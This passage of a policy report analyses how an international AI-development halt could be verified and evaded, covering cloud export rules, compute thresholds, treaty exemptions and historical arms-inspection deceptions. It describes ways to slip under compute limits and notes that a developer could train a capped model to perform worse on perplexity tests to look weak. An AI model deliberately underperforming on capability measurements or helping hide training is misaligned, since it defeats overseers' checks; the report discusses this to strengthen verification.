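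The department then used its existing powers to issue a rule through its export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19 and applies to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips to a data center needs a license if they know the data center will provide such companies with a significant amount of computing. Data centers that already do so must get a license within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, or face future export restrictions.

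This is probably the closest thing to a know-your-customer rule for cloud computing now in force. Chip exporters and data centers must check their customers, including for any direct or indirect Chinese ownership. In January 2024 the department proposed a broader rule that would require American cloud providers to verify the identity of all foreign customers and report large training runs. The Cloud Security Act, a more modest bill from June 2026, would let providers report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

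The new rule would need a much lower threshold to support a strict AI agreement. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and so scores about 16,000. The threshold is therefore

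12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s.

At full speed, 750 H100s would reach the draft treaty's limit in

10²⁴ ÷ (750 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.3 million seconds, or about 15 days.

The rule adds up computing across data centers that share work over a network. Under the rule as Morrison Foerster describes it, a customer could apparently stay below the threshold by renting from several unconnected data centers. Central reporting of the kind Seferis and Fist propose would help close that gap.

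A contractor is harder to catch than a subsidiary because its ownership records won't show who its client is. The rule covers computing provided "to or for" a Chinese company, so it can apply to a Brazilian contractor with a Chinese client, but the data center's operator has to find out who the client is.

The rule can bind foreign data centers because their operators want American chips. It gives the US government no similar leverage over a data center that runs on Huawei's chips, and a Chinese verifier would have the same difficulty with a data center that runs on American chips in a country friendly to the United States.

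### German weapons development after Versailles

Germany used several of these arrangements between the world wars. The 1919 Treaty of Versailles banned it from having tanks, submarines, poison gas and military aircraft. Article 179 also barred Germany from sending military missions abroad and required it to stop its citizens from leaving to train foreign forces. But Article 205 gave Allied inspectors access only to places on German territory.

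The Soviet Union was not a party to the treaty and wanted German technology and training. From 1925 to 1933 the German army ran a secret flying school at Lipetsk, south of Moscow, where about 120 fighter pilots trained, mostly on aircraft bought from the Dutch company Fokker. At the Kama tank school near Kazan, Germans tested prototypes that their makers called tractors. A third site, Tomka, was for testing poison gas. German officers formally left the army before going, and travelled as civilians.

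The German navy used a contractor known as IvS, a design office that German shipyards opened in The Hague in 1922 with the navy's support. IvS designed submarines for other countries' navies, so German engineers could keep working and test their designs at sea. A boat built in Finland became the model for Germany's first new submarines. The German navy commissioned the first of these on June 29, 1935, eleven days after Britain agreed that Germany could have submarines again.

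The steel and arms company Krupp bought a large stake in the Swedish gun maker Bofors, and Krupp's engineers continued their artillery work there. The aircraft maker Junkers built military planes near Malmö.

The inspectors could not visit these places, but the Allied governments learned about some of them. British naval intelligence discovered parts of the submarine work. On December 3, 1926, the Manchester Guardian exposed the army's cooperation with the Soviet Union. Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of government, repeated the charges in parliament, and the German government fell the next day. The Allies still withdrew their inspectors on January 31, 1927, as they had recently agreed to do. The Soviet sites stayed open until Hitler's government ended the cooperation in 1933.

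Access to the foreign sites would have given the inspectors better evidence, but the Allies probably wouldn't have acted on it. By 1926 they cared more about improving relations with Germany than about enforcing the treaty.

Germany's work abroad produced designs and trained people, but it still had to build its tanks and aircraft at home, where others could see them. AI research done abroad could be useful much sooner, because a party can copy a finished model in hours and needs only enough chips to run it.

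### Liability and audits of spending

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, deals with the legal side of this problem. Article I forbids a party to help or encourage anyone to do what the treaty bans. Article VII requires each party to apply its criminal law to its own citizens wherever they are. An AI agreement could copy both rules, but it would need to extend the second to companies, because Article VII covers acts abroad only by individuals. It could also require logging at any data center that a party's companies own or rent, whichever country it is in.

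Liability should work fairly well against private companies, whose managers and researchers would risk prison when they came home. It does little against a government that ordered the work, because that government also decides whom to prosecute.

Auditors could look for outsourced research in a company's accounts. A deal like ByteDance's in Malaysia would be hard to miss, but a serious violation could cost much less. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40 percent of full speed, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 700,000 chip-hours and cost $1.4 million, or 0.014 percent of a $10 billion research budget. A random sample of invoices would probably miss it. Auditors would do better to ask the company for every contract with a cloud provider or AI contractor, then ask the providers for their own records on the company.

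In 1927 a Berlin newspaper exposed part of Germany's program by investigating a film company's finances. It found that a naval officer, Walter Lohmann, had put money into the company from a secret fund. The same fund had helped support the submarine office in The Hague. The defense minister resigned, but the government kept paying for secret rearmament under closer control. Audits are therefore a better check on companies than on states, which can pay from budgets that no outside auditor sees.

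### Countries outside the agreement

None of these measures binds a country that never joined. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt must cover every country to work. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. A party that secretly sent its researchers and models to that competitor could presumably shorten the delay.

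Under their draft, the coalition would first encourage countries to join by offering security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all states to follow if the United States and China lead. The coalition would deny AI chips and the equipment to make them to countries that don't join, and could use sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, it would disrupt any project to develop superintelligence.

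The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is an encouraging precedent. It restricted trade in them with countries that hadn't joined, a later fund helped poorer members pay for substitutes, and eventually every country in the United Nations joined. Countries would have to give up more in an AI halt, since nothing is likely to replace the military and economic advantages they might expect from superintelligence.

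Denying chips should work well against most countries, because so few companies make advanced ones. But it doesn't affect chips that a non-party already has. It also fails if the evading party supplies the chips itself, as China could with Huawei's.

The main objection to these measures is that they rest on coercion. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that hasn't consented to it. A non-party that trained a large model would break no promise, yet two much stronger countries could punish it under rules they wrote and control. They might also overlook a friendly country's project. And if a non-party had nuclear weapons, disrupting its project could start a war.

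Scher and colleagues would answer that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction justifies the pressure. Someone who puts the risk much lower has less reason to accept that pressure. The November rule also pressures third countries. It requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements. It also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls.

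Such pressure may well secure cooperation from countries that depend on trade. Days after the rule took effect, Singapore's prime minister said he did not want companies to use the country to get around American controls, though Singapore's police had already been investigating Megaspeed for a year.

Coercion is much weaker against a non-party working for one of the two leading powers. If China or the United States had placed a covert project in a friendly country, the sponsor could refuse to join sanctions, use its effective veto on the draft's Executive Council to block any joint response, and keep supplying the host.

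## Exemptions and definitions that make evasion unnecessary

A party doesn't need to hide research or move it abroad if the agreement permits it. The agreement may exempt a whole class of projects, usually military ones, or define restricted research so narrowly that the party's work falls outside the definition. The party can then do the work on declared chips with an accurate log, or with no log at all, and an inspector who finds it has no breach to report.

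### National-security exemptions

The European Union's 2024 AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national-security purposes, even if a private company builds them. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature the same year, excludes national defense and doesn't require its parties to cover activities that protect their national security. Both also exempt most research on unreleased systems. The research exemption is reasonable in rules about how AI affects the public, but in an agreement on AI research it would exempt most of what the agreement was meant to control.

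Both texts are too recent to show how far governments will stretch them. Three older weapons treaties have a longer record.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. The standard inspection agreement from the early 1970s lets a country withdraw material for a military use other than weapons, such as a submarine reactor. The country reports how much it has withdrawn, but it doesn't need the agency's approval for the military use or have to reveal secrets about it. No country used the clause in its first 50 years. Canada considered it in the late 1980s, then dropped its plan for nuclear submarines. Iran told the agency in 2018 that it intended to build naval reactors, and Australia began talks with the agency after agreeing in 2021 to acquire submarines fuelled with weapons-grade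 uranium. The clause hasn't led to a bomb, but it gives any country with a nuclear submarine program a lawful reason to keep nuclear material away from inspectors.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful" justification. In September 2001, The New York Times revealed three secret American projects that relied on this wording. The CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomb, one Pentagon agency had assembled a small germ factory from commercial equipment, and another planned to make a vaccine-resistant strain of anthrax. The government said all three were defensive because it needed to understand the threats. Some arms-control experts thought the bomb broke the treaty whatever its purpose. A rival that discovered such projects would have had trouble telling them from preparations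 for an attack.

An AI agreement could easily acquire a similar exemption. People discussing the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues have suggested that the international authority run its own closely supervised project to estimate how far a covert project could have got. If the authority is allowed to do restricted research for protective reasons, governments will probably ask for the same right.

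The Chemical Weapons Convention permits toxic chemicals for law enforcement, including riot control. In October 2002, Russian forces pumped an aerosol of powerful anesthetics into a Moscow theater where militants were holding more than 800 people, and over 120 hostages died. The treaty's members did not declare this a breach. It was not until December 2021 that they decided the law-enforcement clause doesn't cover aerosols of this kind, and Russia voted against the decision.

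### The American bills of late 2026

Three bills in the US Congress would regulate frontier AI, and all would put the regulator in the Commerce Department. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the MONITOR Act as a licensing system for advanced models, the FRONTIER Act as the least prescriptive of the three, and the SAFE AI Act as the strongest.

The FRONTIER Act contains the clearest exemption. The Office of Rep. Trahan's (2026) summary of the July version defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes harm from "lawful federal activity", so a lawful military cyberattack that used a model and caused $2 billion in damage apparently wouldn't count. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), also limits its stated purpose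 to AI "in interstate and foreign commerce". A government lawyer could use both phrases to argue that the law doesn't cover a model the government trains for itself, though neither phrase expressly exempts such a model.

The position is less clear for the other two bills. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents the SAFE AI Act as a set of requirements for frontier labs and doesn't mention government projects. The comparison by Hashim and colleagues doesn't settle whether any of the three bills would cover the military.

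The gap may matter little while private companies train the best models. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside those companies to test models before anyone uses them, even internally, so they could see a model before the Pentagon received it. They would not see a project in a government laboratory. A foreign government would also have little reason to trust American evaluators to report on an American military project.

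### What counts as restricted research

Negotiators can argue about military exemptions because the text states them, but a gap in a definition may go unnoticed until someone uses it.

MIRI acknowledges that it doesn't yet have a good working definition of restricted research. Scher leaves the question open to concentrate on verification. The draft names four kinds of research: training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop, distributed training that could escape monitoring, advances in making AI chips, and better chip designs. It permits work on specific applications that "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". Many ordinary projects fall near one of these boundaries.

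Some models learn while people use them, which blurs the line between training and inference. The draft counts a process as a training run if it optimizes the model's parameters. An assistant that writes its lessons in a file and rereads them later is therefore not training, however much it improves. If the assistant updates its parameters after each conversation, it is training, but in very small amounts. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so updating a model with 100 billion parameters on a conversation of 10,000 tokens takes

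6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁴ = 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP.

At a million conversations a day, the total passes 10²² FLOP in under two days and 10²⁴ in about five and a half months. The draft doesn't specify when successive updates to one model count as a single run, so a company could call this a million tiny runs, each far below any limit, while an inspector could call it one illegal run.

Safety research can also make models more capable. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings guide a model's training, partly to make AI follow human intentions. Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. The method then helped make language models successful products. The draft treaty lets its technical body authorize safety evaluations, including training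 runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. But to learn how dangerous a model could become, evaluators have to bring out its best performance, and the techniques for doing that are useful to anyone.

Product tuning is hardest to distinguish from research in the case of programming tools, because programming is a specific application but also much of what an AI researcher does. Suppose a company trains its coding assistant to find errors in large programs. Customers want this, and the company labels the work honestly. The same skill makes the assistant better at running AI experiments.

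A company can generate training data without training a model. In January 2025, DeepSeek used its R1 model to prepare about 800,000 examples, then trained smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on them, which made those models much better at mathematics. If one company had sold the examples as a textbook and another had done the training, the first company's log would have shown only inference. The draft lists data generation as one of the methods used to create frontier models, so a new technique for generating data could be restricted. It is less clear whether the ban would cover a large dataset produced by known techniques.

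Chip design has the same difficulty, because an improvement made for one kind of chip often helps another. A company that develops faster memory for weather forecasting could end up with a better part for AI chips. Scher suggests that the few companies that sell chip-design software could help confine its use to permitted work. Inspectors could also take new chips apart and measure whether they had become better at AI. Inspection is probably more useful in borderline cases, because inspectors wouldn't have to decide what the designers intended.

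### Why activity gathers below a threshold

Numerical limits avoid some of these arguments. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they propose limiting computing power instead.

The proposal sets the threshold above which training runs need approval at 10²² FLOP, because models trained with that much computing have so far seemed harmless and a hobbyist wouldn't reach it by accident. It sets the cluster limit at 16 H100-equivalents because few individuals own that many chips and smaller clusters would be very hard to find. The proposal describes both numbers as guesses and suggests that the cluster limit may have to fall to eight.

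The definitions close some obvious gaps. A developer can't reduce its count by calculating with less precise numbers, because the draft counts the higher of the 16-bit equivalent and the total number of operations. Chips in separate buildings count as one cluster if they share a connection faster than 25 gigabits per second or work together on a job. The draft also forbids breaking up an existing cluster to escape the limit.

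A run of 1.1 × 10²² FLOP needs the inspectors' approval and one of 0.9 × 10²² doesn't, so most developers would choose the smaller run if it served their purpose, including those with nothing to hide. Inspectors would then find many runs just below the threshold and couldn't treat a run as suspicious just because of its size.

Unapproved runs could support a lot of research. About two-thirds of the innovations that Barnett studied used less than 10²² FLOP in total. A cluster of 16 H100s could complete a run of that size in about a week, or around 50 a year. A company with 20 such clusters in separate buildings could do 1,000 a year. If the buildings shared no fast connection and the researchers exchanged only conclusions, the company could argue that each cluster was separate. The research itself might still be illegal, but no computing limit would alert an inspector to it.

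Nvidia responded to American export controls by designing chips to fit just within them, so Chinese customers could buy the chips legally and didn't have to smuggle them. The October 2022 rules covered chips that were above a certain speed and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which was above the speed threshold but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, and later the H800. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. After the US government rewrote the rules in October 2023, Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit the new limits.

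Scher and colleagues cite the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty as a precedent for numerical limits. Navies responded to it much as Nvidia did. The treaty capped cruisers at 10,000 tons, and its members soon built cruisers at or close to that size. It also didn't count aircraft carriers of 10,000 tons or less toward each navy's total, so Japan designed a carrier of about 8,000 tons, the *Ryūjō*. A 1930 treaty ended this exemption, but only after construction of the ship had begun.

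Measurement errors make activity near a limit harder to judge. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. In the 1980s the US government accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, but many seismologists thought the US had overestimated the size of the explosions by using a formula based on the geology of Nevada. An inspector whose estimate of a training run's compute could be wrong by 20 percent would have the same problem judging any run close to 10²² FLOP.

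### Perplexity as a yardstick

A limit on capability would avoid some of the problems of counting operations, if someone could measure capability well. The SAFE AI Act would need such a measure too. According to Hashim and colleagues, the act would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development.

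OpenAI's proposal of November 30 for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability came with a suggested yardstick. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, favored perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N tokens that actually come next, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

For two tokens with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4. A better model gives the right tokens higher probabilities, so its perplexity is lower. Perplexity takes little compute to measure, doesn't depend on choosing a set of tasks, and changes smoothly as models improve.

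On December 4, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that using it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning.

The last point is probably the most serious for an agreement. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text. A developer at the limit could therefore keep improving its models in a way the limit didn't measure, without breaking any rule.

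Companies usually want a high benchmark score, so testers keep the questions secret to prevent gaming. Under a cap, a developer wants its model to look weak, and it can do this even when the test text is secret by training the finished model to predict all text a little worse. Inspectors would do better to measure perplexity during the first stage of training, when the developer is trying to improve prediction, and to use replay to check that they have the real model. They would still need separate limits on later training.

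### Lists, revisions and rulings

Negotiators could close many gaps by listing what is permitted and forbidding the rest. The draft does this for training methods, and an agreement could extend it to all work on declared chips, for example by allowing only registered models and research in named fields. An activity the drafters hadn't thought of would then be forbidden until someone approved it.

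A closed list would burden honest researchers most, since they would have to wait for approval of anything new. Its entries would also need definitions, because "medical diagnosis" could describe either a program that reads X-rays or a general model that reads every medical paper and plans experiments.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a general rule that forbids any toxic chemical unless its purpose is permitted, and it uses lists of particular chemicals to organize routine inspections. Novichok nerve agents were therefore illegal as weapons long before the members added them to the lists in 2019. An AI agreement with a similar general rule could treat the use of an unlisted method as a breach if its purpose was forbidden, though inspectors would have to prove the purpose.

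Thresholds also need regular revision, because better methods reduce the computing that a given capability needs. At the two rates of progress given earlier, today's 16-chip limit would have to fall to between 0.6 and about five chips after three years to remain equivalent. The draft's ban on research should slow these gains, but a single discovery could cancel out the slowdown. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the computing needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of progress at the usual rate.

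The draft lets the head of its technical body revise the thresholds, the cluster limit and the boundaries of restricted research immediately if delay would be dangerous. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The United States and China each have a veto there, so either could reopen a gap that benefits it by blocking approval. A better rule might keep an emergency change in force until the Council agreed to remove it, although governments would give up more control.

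For doubtful cases, the draft creates a Research Controls division, to which every party sends a representative. Researchers, organizations and governments could ask it what counts as restricted research. It would also sort restricted research into banned research and controlled research, which may continue under monitoring. The second category would let the division put an unclear project under inspection without first proving it dangerous.

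Scher and colleagues compare this role to that of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which makes everyday decisions about what counts as an American nuclear secret. Unlike that agency, which serves one government, the new division would have to reach decisions among rivals, which can be slow. Nineteen years passed between the Moscow theater siege and the ruling on aerosols. Rulings would be more useful if a project of uncertain status had to stop, or accept monitoring, until the division decided. After a clear ruling against a project, a party that continued it could no longer claim a misunderstanding.

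### Inspecting military sites

Lists and rulings won't help if inspectors can't enter the buildings where exempt work happens. Article VII of the draft allows lighter checks at sensitive sites, with more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that militaries and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, but still require proof that these organizations aren't using their data centers for dangerous AI work.

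Under the draft, how closely a site is checked depends on how likely it is to be used for AI and how sensitive it is. A large military AI center scores high on both, but the first calls for stricter checks and the second for lighter ones. The draft doesn't specify which should prevail, so a party could exploit the gap by moving its best chips to a military base.

Inspectors can learn something about a site without entering it. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors watched the gates of each other's former missile factories for 13 years. They could weigh large vehicles as they left and in some cases X-ray them, but couldn't enter the factories. Inspectors outside a data center could similarly count the chips going in and measure power, heat and network traffic, though this would indicate the site's capacity more reliably than its purpose.

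A sealed audit of the kind described earlier would reveal more, though only the verdict would leave the building. This should suit an intelligence agency running a few approved models. Such an audit would be much harder to arrange for secret research, because someone would have to decide whether each program was permitted, and even the verdict might reveal something about a weapon.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state cover sensitive equipment and restrict inspectors' movements during a short-notice inspection, provided it tries to address their concerns in other ways. According to Scher, no party has ever requested such an inspection, so these rules remain untested in a real dispute. The AI draft would allow up to 20 short-notice inspections a year in each country, subject to the Executive Council's approval.

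Under the draft's strongest provision, if no acceptable check exists, the operator must switch the chips off and inspectors must confirm that they stay off. This would prevent a military from using secrecy as an exemption, though it may also be the provision that generals would oppose most.

### The case for exemptions

Major powers may refuse to sign an agreement that has no exemptions. Scher and colleagues expect countries with large militaries and economies to join only if membership serves their security. They include lighter checks at sensitive sites partly to make their treaty more acceptable, but warn that unequal treatment could make it look unfair. The nuclear inspection agreements have a naval clause for a similar reason, because countries such as Italy and the Netherlands wanted to keep the option of nuclear-powered ships.

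An agreement with a large exemption can still do a lot of good. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests, which were hard to detect from abroad. Nuclear powers then carried out more than a thousand of them and kept developing new warheads. But American, Soviet and British tests stopped spreading fallout through the atmosphere, and ending that fallout had been one of the main reasons for the treaty.

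How much an AI agreement could safely exempt depends on its aim. Suppose each leading power could keep 100,000 H100-equivalents at military sites, where inspectors could count the chips but never see the work. In Plan A's scenario, that would be 0.05 percent of the world's AI computing power at the start of 2029, or half the lowest estimate of what China might hide anyway. The exemption would add fairly little to a risk the plan already accepts, as long as the best models stayed out of those sites. Under the draft treaty's halt, the same chips running at full speed could reach the absolute limit for new training in less than three hours.

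## What past concealment from arms inspectors shows

There has not yet been an AI agreement to evade, so the evidence on how long a state can hide forbidden work comes from older weapons treaties. Five large deceptions are well documented.

| Country | What it declared | What it hid | How long | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Research reactors and their fuel | Uranium enrichment and bomb design | About 10 years, to 1991 | Defeat in war, then inspections with unusual powers |
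| Soviet Union | No biological weapons | A very large biological weapons program | 14 years after the treaty took effect | A scientist's defection |
| North Korea | One batch of plutonium | Earlier and later batches | Months after its declaration | Analysis of dust samples |
| Iran | Civilian nuclear research | Enrichment research and two plants | About 17 years | An exiled opposition group, then foreign intelligence |
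| Syria | 26 chemical weapons sites | Bombs, rockets and probably many more sites | Over 12 years | A new government's cooperation |

### Iraq's second program at an inspected site

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, so IAEA inspectors checked its declared nuclear material. According to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), they visited the Tuwaitha research center twice a year and saw two reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. These took up little more than a quarter of the site. Iraq did much of its secret work in the other buildings. *Timeline Iraq* (Baute, 2004) reports that the inspectors missed this work for a decade because their job was only to verify what Iraq had declared.

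The secret work was mostly enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235 from the natural 0.7 percent to the roughly 90 percent that bomb designers prefer. Iraq used calutrons, machines that separate the two main kinds of uranium with large magnets. The United States had abandoned the method after the Second World War.

The program came to light only because Iraq lost the Gulf War of 1991. The UN Security Council then demanded a full declaration and let inspectors go almost anywhere. Iraq first denied having any material usable in weapons. In May the first team found burned records, buildings stripped of equipment, and rubble scattered to cover traces. Iraq had described another site, Tarmiya, as a transformer factory, but the inspectors noticed its electricity supply was far too large for that.

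After the team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. Veterans of the Manhattan Project studied the team's pictures of Tarmiya, and the discs turned out to be calutron magnets. A second team traced the magnets to a military camp, but guards kept the inspectors out for three days, and by then the equipment was gone.

The team then arrived unannounced at another camp. While the guards argued at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving from the back. Two others chased it and photographed nearly a hundred trucks loaded with equipment. On July 7 Iraq declared three enrichment methods, and it disclosed nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium it had never reported.

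According to a history on exportcontrols.info, Iraq began a crash program in 1990 to make a bomb from highly enriched fuel that it had declared and the IAEA was inspecting. The IAEA visited only every six months, so Iraq could have removed the fuel long before anyone counted it again. Random audits of an AI log have the same weakness if they come too late to stop a training run.

### The Soviet Union's civilian institutes

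The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and the treaty took effect in 1975. It provides for no inspections. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet government expanded its biological weapons program after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories set up in the early 1970s that officially made vaccines and medicines. Some of the sites did make them, which gave the staff and equipment an innocent explanation.

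In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. One of them, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, later led a team that worked out where the victims had been when the anthrax leaked. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. The team published its findings in 1994, 15 years after the leak.

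By then the secret was out, because Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, had defected to Britain in 1989. American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and saw equipment that made little sense for vaccines, but their hosts denied having a weapons program. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed, but Russia never opened its military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors.

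This is probably the closest of the five cases to AI research, because the forbidden and permitted work used much the same equipment and differed largely in purpose. Even experts who were inside the right building couldn't get anyone to admit the violation.

### North Korea's plutonium

In May 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. IAEA inspectors wiped surfaces in the laboratory where it had done this and had the dust analyzed.

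Plutonium carries a kind of clock. One form, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then starts to build up again. If R is the amount of americium divided by the amount of plutonium-241 left, the number of years since separation is

t = 14.3 × ln(1 + R) ÷ ln 2

A ratio of 5 percent means about one year has passed, 10 percent means two, and 16 percent means three. The North Korean samples pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium also didn't match the waste that North Korea said came from the same operation.

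American satellite images showed two undeclared sites that probably held waste from the other operations. North Korea had tried to disguise one of the sites. The IAEA asked to visit both in February 1993, but North Korea refused and in March announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The samples had shown within months that the declaration was false, but not how much plutonium was missing. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

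### Natanz and Fordow

Iran began researching enrichment in 1985. It used centrifuges, fast-spinning tubes that enrich uranium with far less electricity than calutrons. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building a large plant at Natanz.

Under the rules Iran had accepted, it had to report a new plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material, so the plant itself was not clearly a violation. The clearer breaches were importing uranium in 1991 without reporting it and experimenting with that uranium.

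Some of those experiments took place in a Tehran workshop called Kalaye Electric. Iran said it had only made and tested centrifuge parts there, without uranium. It refused to let inspectors take samples until August 2003, and had renovated the building by then. The samples still contained particles of enriched uranium, and in October Iran admitted to testing centrifuges with uranium.

Some particles were highly enriched, which suggested that Iran had come close to making bomb material. Iran said they came from contaminated second-hand parts it had bought. In 2005 the IAEA compared the particles with samples from Pakistan, where the parts had come from, and the results largely supported Iran's explanation. The particles proved that the account of the workshop was false, but it was also wrong to infer from them that Iran had nearly made bomb material.

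Iran built its second plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near the city of Qom, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges. It told the IAEA about the plant in September 2009, days before the American, British and French leaders announced that they knew of it. Their intelligence services had been watching the site for some time.

### Syria's declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It submitted its declaration the next month. Governments were fairly satisfied with the declaration at first. Canada had compared it with intelligence, and a Canadian official called it "pretty accurate" in testimony published on openparliament.ca. The official said that this view was shared by Canada's main partners and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical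 Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the treaty.

Doubts grew within a year. President Bashar al-Assad's government amended the declaration 20 times, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile* (2025). The government denied having made chemical weapons at one facility, but the OPCW found that samples and other evidence pointed to nerve agents being produced or loaded into weapons there, as quoted by Al-Bab (2020).

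The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared. But by January 2026, inspectors had resolved only seven of their 26 questions about what was missing from the declaration. They also had information on more than 100 further locations that might have been part of the program.

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors in. In May 2026 the inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several sites, Newsday reported. The United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons* notes that the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. Russia, Assad's former ally, accused the OPCW of rushing to assign blame. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs,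 according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

Even a cooperative government may never be able to complete the record. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Syria's ambassador to the OPCW doubts a fully accurate declaration is possible. Israeli air strikes and the regional war have made the remnants of the chemical weapons program harder to find.

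### The false alarm of 2003

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that then searched the country, found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear program had ended in 1991.

Iraq had created much of the suspicion itself. In 1991 it secretly destroyed weapons and the documents about them, which made a full accounting impossible, according to *Observations and Lessons Learned* by UNMOVIC, the UN body that inspected Iraq in 2002 and 2003. Iraq had also lied so often that inspectors had little reason to believe it when it told the truth. They expected it to prove that nothing remained, which UNMOVIC considered impossible in many cases.

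Anthrax was one of the gaps. Iraq couldn't show that it had destroyed all the anthrax it had made, and in March 2003 UNMOVIC still thought about 10,000 liters might exist. Iraqi scientists later told American investigators that they had poured some out near one of Saddam Hussein's palaces in 1991 and had been afraid to admit it.

A gap in the records is evidence of cheating only if an honest party would be less likely to have one. Suppose inspectors think there is a 30 percent chance that a state is hiding weapons. A guilty state would have a gap 95 percent of the time, but after a war and a hasty destruction of files, an innocent one would have a gap 80 percent of the time. Finding a gap should then raise the estimate only to

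(0.3 × 0.95) ÷ (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 34 percent.

If an innocent state would have a gap only 5 percent of the time, the same finding would raise the estimate to 89 percent.

Attested logs should make a gap more informative, because an honest operator with working equipment will rarely have one. But logs don't cover anything that happened before logging began. A government that can't account for 20,000 chips bought three years before an agreement may have hidden them, or its companies may have kept poor records. The parties could reduce this problem by agreeing on an initial inventory while the sellers' records are fresh.

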